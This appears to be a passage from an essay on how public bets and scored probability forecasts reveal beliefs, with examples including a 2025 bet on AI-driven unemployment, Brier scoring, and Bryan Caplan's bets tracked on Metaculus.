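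A bet made as a hedge can misrepresent what the bettor believes, even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who argues that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns. It also gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who bet against black holes existing after years of studying them. If they existed, he would have the satisfaction of having helped to discover them, and if they didn't, he would win the bet.

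A bet from May 2025 combines several of these motives. Grilo, who had offered to bet against short AI timelines "or what they supposedly imply", risked $2,000 against $1,000 from David Manheim, an experienced forecaster. Manheim wins if US unemployment rises above 8% by about the middle of 2027. His break-even probability is 33%. He later wrote that the terms were close to fair by his own estimate and that he mainly wanted his pessimism on the record. He also called the bet a hedge, because money would be worth more to him if he was right. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to him in that case, his break-even probability falls to 20%.

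A commenter objected that people should make bets they expect to be very profitable, because a bettor who gives up expected profit just to get a bet signed also gives up most of what others could learn from it. Suppose Manheim thought the chance was 35% and Grilo thought it was 5%. With a $3,000 pot, Manheim would expect to gain only $50 and Grilo $850. A reader who knew Grilo's estimate and assumed that the odds lay halfway between the two would put Manheim's above 60%. Odds of 4:1 would have been halfway, so the reader would have correctly inferred 35%. Another commenter suggested that 3:1 or better for Manheim would have been a better signal.

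The objection is right about readers who see only the odds. But Manheim also told people that the odds were close to his own estimate, which is more precise than anything they could have inferred from a profitable bet. The larger weakness is that the claim he bet on doesn't isolate the effect of AI. He expected trouble partly because of AI and partly because of American economic policy, so he could win because of an ordinary recession that had nothing to do with AI.

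### Bets beside scored forecasts

An alternative to betting is to ask many people for probabilities on the same questions and score their answers. Everyone answers every question and nobody needs an opponent, so forecasters can't choose only the questions where someone else's view is foolish. The scores also depend on the exact probability. If Ana says 60% and Clara says 90%, both would take the same side of an even bet, but if the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01.

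The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, has published both long-range forecasts and early evidence of how accurate experts' forecasts are. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expects AGI in 2050 if it arrives before 2100, a forecast that nobody will be able to score for a long time. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is better evidence of the direction of a whole group's error than any single bet. But the benchmark forecasts, like overlapping bets, are not independent, because one burst of progress can make them all look too low at once.

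Graders can also check the dated predictions in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Alexander helped to write. A scenario describes one path, so they can measure whether events are running ahead of or behind it. To measure calibration, they would need many predictions, each with a probability. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 unrelated events, the share that happen will usually vary by chance between 61% and 79%. With 20 events, the range is about 50% to 90%.

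A bet is better than a survey at showing that a person will risk money on being right, and it forces an opponent to attack the wording before anyone relies on it. A survey may pay people the same amount whatever they answer, and a careless expert may put down a round number. Bettors can get most of the advantages of both by publishing a probability with the bet. Caplan eventually did this for his bet on economics exams. The even odds he accepted in January 2023 showed only which side he favoured, but two months later he published his chance of winning as 10–15%. If he loses, the bet will count as a defeat, but the later forecast, taken as 12.5%, will earn an excellent Brier score of about 0.016.

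Outsiders' forecasts of a bet can be compared with the bettor's own. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) contains forecasting questions about Caplan's bets, and in Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, 23 forecasters gave him a 95% chance of winning one on college enrolment. If he had given himself a 99% chance at the same time, a win would favour his forecast over the crowd's by only 1.04 to 1, while a loss would favour the crowd's by 5 to 1.

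Ana could publish four things beside each bet:

- her probability and the date she gave it;
- the odds, and the worst odds she would have accepted;
- any other reason she had for betting, such as publicity, a hedge or a charity she wanted to help;
- a probability for every serious offer she turned down.

The last item matters most for her record, because it lets readers score the questions she avoided as well as the ones she chose. She may not want Ben to see her probability while they are bargaining, since he could use it to demand better odds. She can send it to a friend before the bargaining starts and publish it once she and Ben have signed.
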